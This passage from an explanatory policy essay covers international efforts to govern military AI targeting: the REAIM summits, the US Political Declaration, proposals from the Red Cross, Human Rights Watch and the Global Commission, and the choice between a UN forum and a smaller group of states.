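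Not all American allies want a treaty. In 2024 Japan told the UN that it did not intend to develop lethal autonomous weapons without any human involvement, but that it wanted "effective rules" rather than binding ones. 日本時事新聞 considers this position partly reasonable because China, Russia and North Korea might all stay outside a protocol that bound Japan.

### The REAIM summits and the Political Declaration

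The Netherlands held the first REAIM summit in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a short "call to action" in which they acknowledged that human oversight has to allow for people's limited time and capacity. Those limits are the central difficulty when approvals come every 43 seconds, but the governments did not say how much time is enough.

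The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a *Blueprint for Action*. It lists decision-support systems in combat among the uses that need attention, and calls for appropriate human involvement and safeguards against malfunctions and bias. About 60 states again endorsed the document, but this time China did not. At A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed 20 principles, which included testing, risk assessment, training and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse them.

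The number of endorsements fell by about 40 percent in three years. It is hard to know how much of the drop was due to the text, which was more detailed than the first one, and how much to worse relations between governments. Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. According to Just Security, the summits' strength is bringing governments and companies together (UNIDIR announced its framework for industry at A Coruña), and Nairobi should give countries of the global south better access to the developers.

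The United States launched its *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at the first summit, and published the final text in November 2023. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024. Of the texts from these forums, it fits the warehouse best, because it explicitly covers software that helps people make decisions. The endorsing states said they would:

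- give each military AI capability explicit, well-defined uses and test it for those uses throughout its life
- train the people who use or approve it to understand its limits and to guard against automation bias
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses
- be able to detect unintended behavior and switch the system off

A coalition that followed all of this would probably have tested the warehouse software's ability to find rocket stores, and the officer would know to be suspicious of the 0.91. But the declaration does not say what the tests must show or what the officer must see before she acts. NATO's principles have the same gaps, which is unsurprising because many of the same governments endorsed both.

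The endorsing states had set up working groups, including one on assurance, meaning evidence that a system does what it should. That group could have discussed common test files. Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on the declaration, even though the declaration had "considerable traction among like-minded states". Nothing prevents the other states from continuing without the United States, which makes most of the software. Most of the officers who have to decide whether to trust that software serve in the remaining states.

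### Three sets of proposals

The Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the REAIM Global Commission have each proposed more concrete measures than governments have accepted. The commission is a group of experts that the Netherlands set up after the first summit. It published its main report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025.

| | Red Cross | Human Rights Watch | Global Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
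| Main subject | Autonomous weapons | AI in military decisions, including targeting | All military uses of AI |
| Main measure | A treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limiting the rest | A moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist | Legal and ethical requirements throughout design, testing and use |
| Would it stop the warehouse strike? | No, because a person chose the target | Perhaps, depending on what "basis" means | No, but it might improve the information the officer sees |

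The Red Cross's proposal is the easiest to write as law, because a government can say whether a weapon is meant to attack people and can test, at least roughly, how predictable it is. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also help with the 20-second missile problem, since it would allow an interceptor that reliably hits only incoming missiles. But the treaty would not protect the occupants of a building that a person had put on a target list after reading a bad software recommendation. The Red Cross does hold that advisory software may inform the legal judgments in targeting, but that people must make those judgments.

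Human Rights Watch's moratorium applies directly to the warehouse case, but its weakness is the ambiguous word "basis". Suppose the software finds the building and an analyst then confirms the rockets from a new image and an informant. Her commander could reasonably say that her work is the basis for the strike. If she only glances at the software's own image, the basis is the software's output. A workable version might define the basis of a strike as the evidence left in the file without the AI output, and prohibit the strike if that evidence is not enough to identify the target.

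This rule would have been demanding in Iran, where analysts would have needed separate evidence for each of the roughly 4,000 dynamic targets, often within hours. It would also have caught different mistakes from the one at Minab, where the file would still have contained the DIA's wrong label without any AI output. To catch that kind of mistake too, the rule would have to require that the remaining evidence be recent and come from more than one source.

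The Global Commission's approach would probably be the easiest for armed forces to accept, because it does not require them to stop using anything. It also covers the providers, who decide early whether the image date appears next to the score or three screens away. But the approach is so general that a government can call almost any system responsible by design until someone specifies what the design must include. The commission is firmer about nuclear weapons and wants the decision to use them to stay with people.

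None of the three gives figures for error rates, the number of reviewers or the minutes spent on each target. The omission is understandable when the aim is wide support, but someone would have to add those figures before an officer could use the resulting standards.

### A universal forum or a smaller group

The strongest reason to work through the UN is that AI targeting is spreading well beyond NATO, and a check that only careful armies adopt doesn't protect people within range of other armies. Countries where strikes happen also have no seat in an allied working group.

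Just Security argues that a UN process would still be universal without the United States, because Washington could join at any time. It also suggests that requiring consensus for any outcome could make the United States and Russia more open to engaging, though it says the current American administration would almost certainly not take part directly. The November conference shows the risk of requiring consensus, since Russia took part under that rule and the resulting text did not include the word "negotiate".

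A smaller group of willing states could move faster. Ten allies, for example, might exchange test files or error rates that they would never show to Russia or China. They could also set numerical standards in their agreement and revise them every year. But the group would probably not include the United States at present, so it could not set rules for American use of Maven. Its leverage would come from what its members buy and the data they supply.

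It would also need a rule for fighting alongside states that have not joined. Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty allows members to take part in operations with states that still use the weapons, but members may not use them, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is under the members' exclusive control. A similar clause for AI would let a Dutch pilot fly in a coalition whose American planners use unchecked AI target nominations, but would not let the pilot bomb an unchecked target. This is close to a red card, a coalition member's right to refuse a mission, with the condition for refusal published in advance.

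States can also leave agreements they joined willingly. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty banning antipersonnel mines because of the threat from Russia. If allies agreed to checks that slowed them down, the members closest to Russia might be the first to drop out. They would have more reason to stay if the agreement required checks that take only seconds for targets in open fields and longer checks for targets in towns.

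The better forum depends largely on the check. Every army is already supposed to respect the red cross and red crescent, so tests for recognizing those emblems suit the UN or the Red Cross. A common format for reporting the locations of hospitals and schools suits them too. But reporting locations protects these sites only from attackers who want to avoid hitting them. In Syria, aid organizations gave the coordinates of hospitals to the UN, which passed them to Russia and others, and bombs still hit several of the sites.

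States will probably share realistic target files and models' error rates only within a small group, but they could still pursue both kinds of check at once. They could aim for 1 March 2027, when the expert group begins work on its instrument, and the Nairobi summit in April. A few governments could bring a common set of emblem pictures to Nairobi, including faded, partly hidden and fake emblems, and invite the companies there to run their models on it. This would require only the companies' consent, not a mandate or a treaty.
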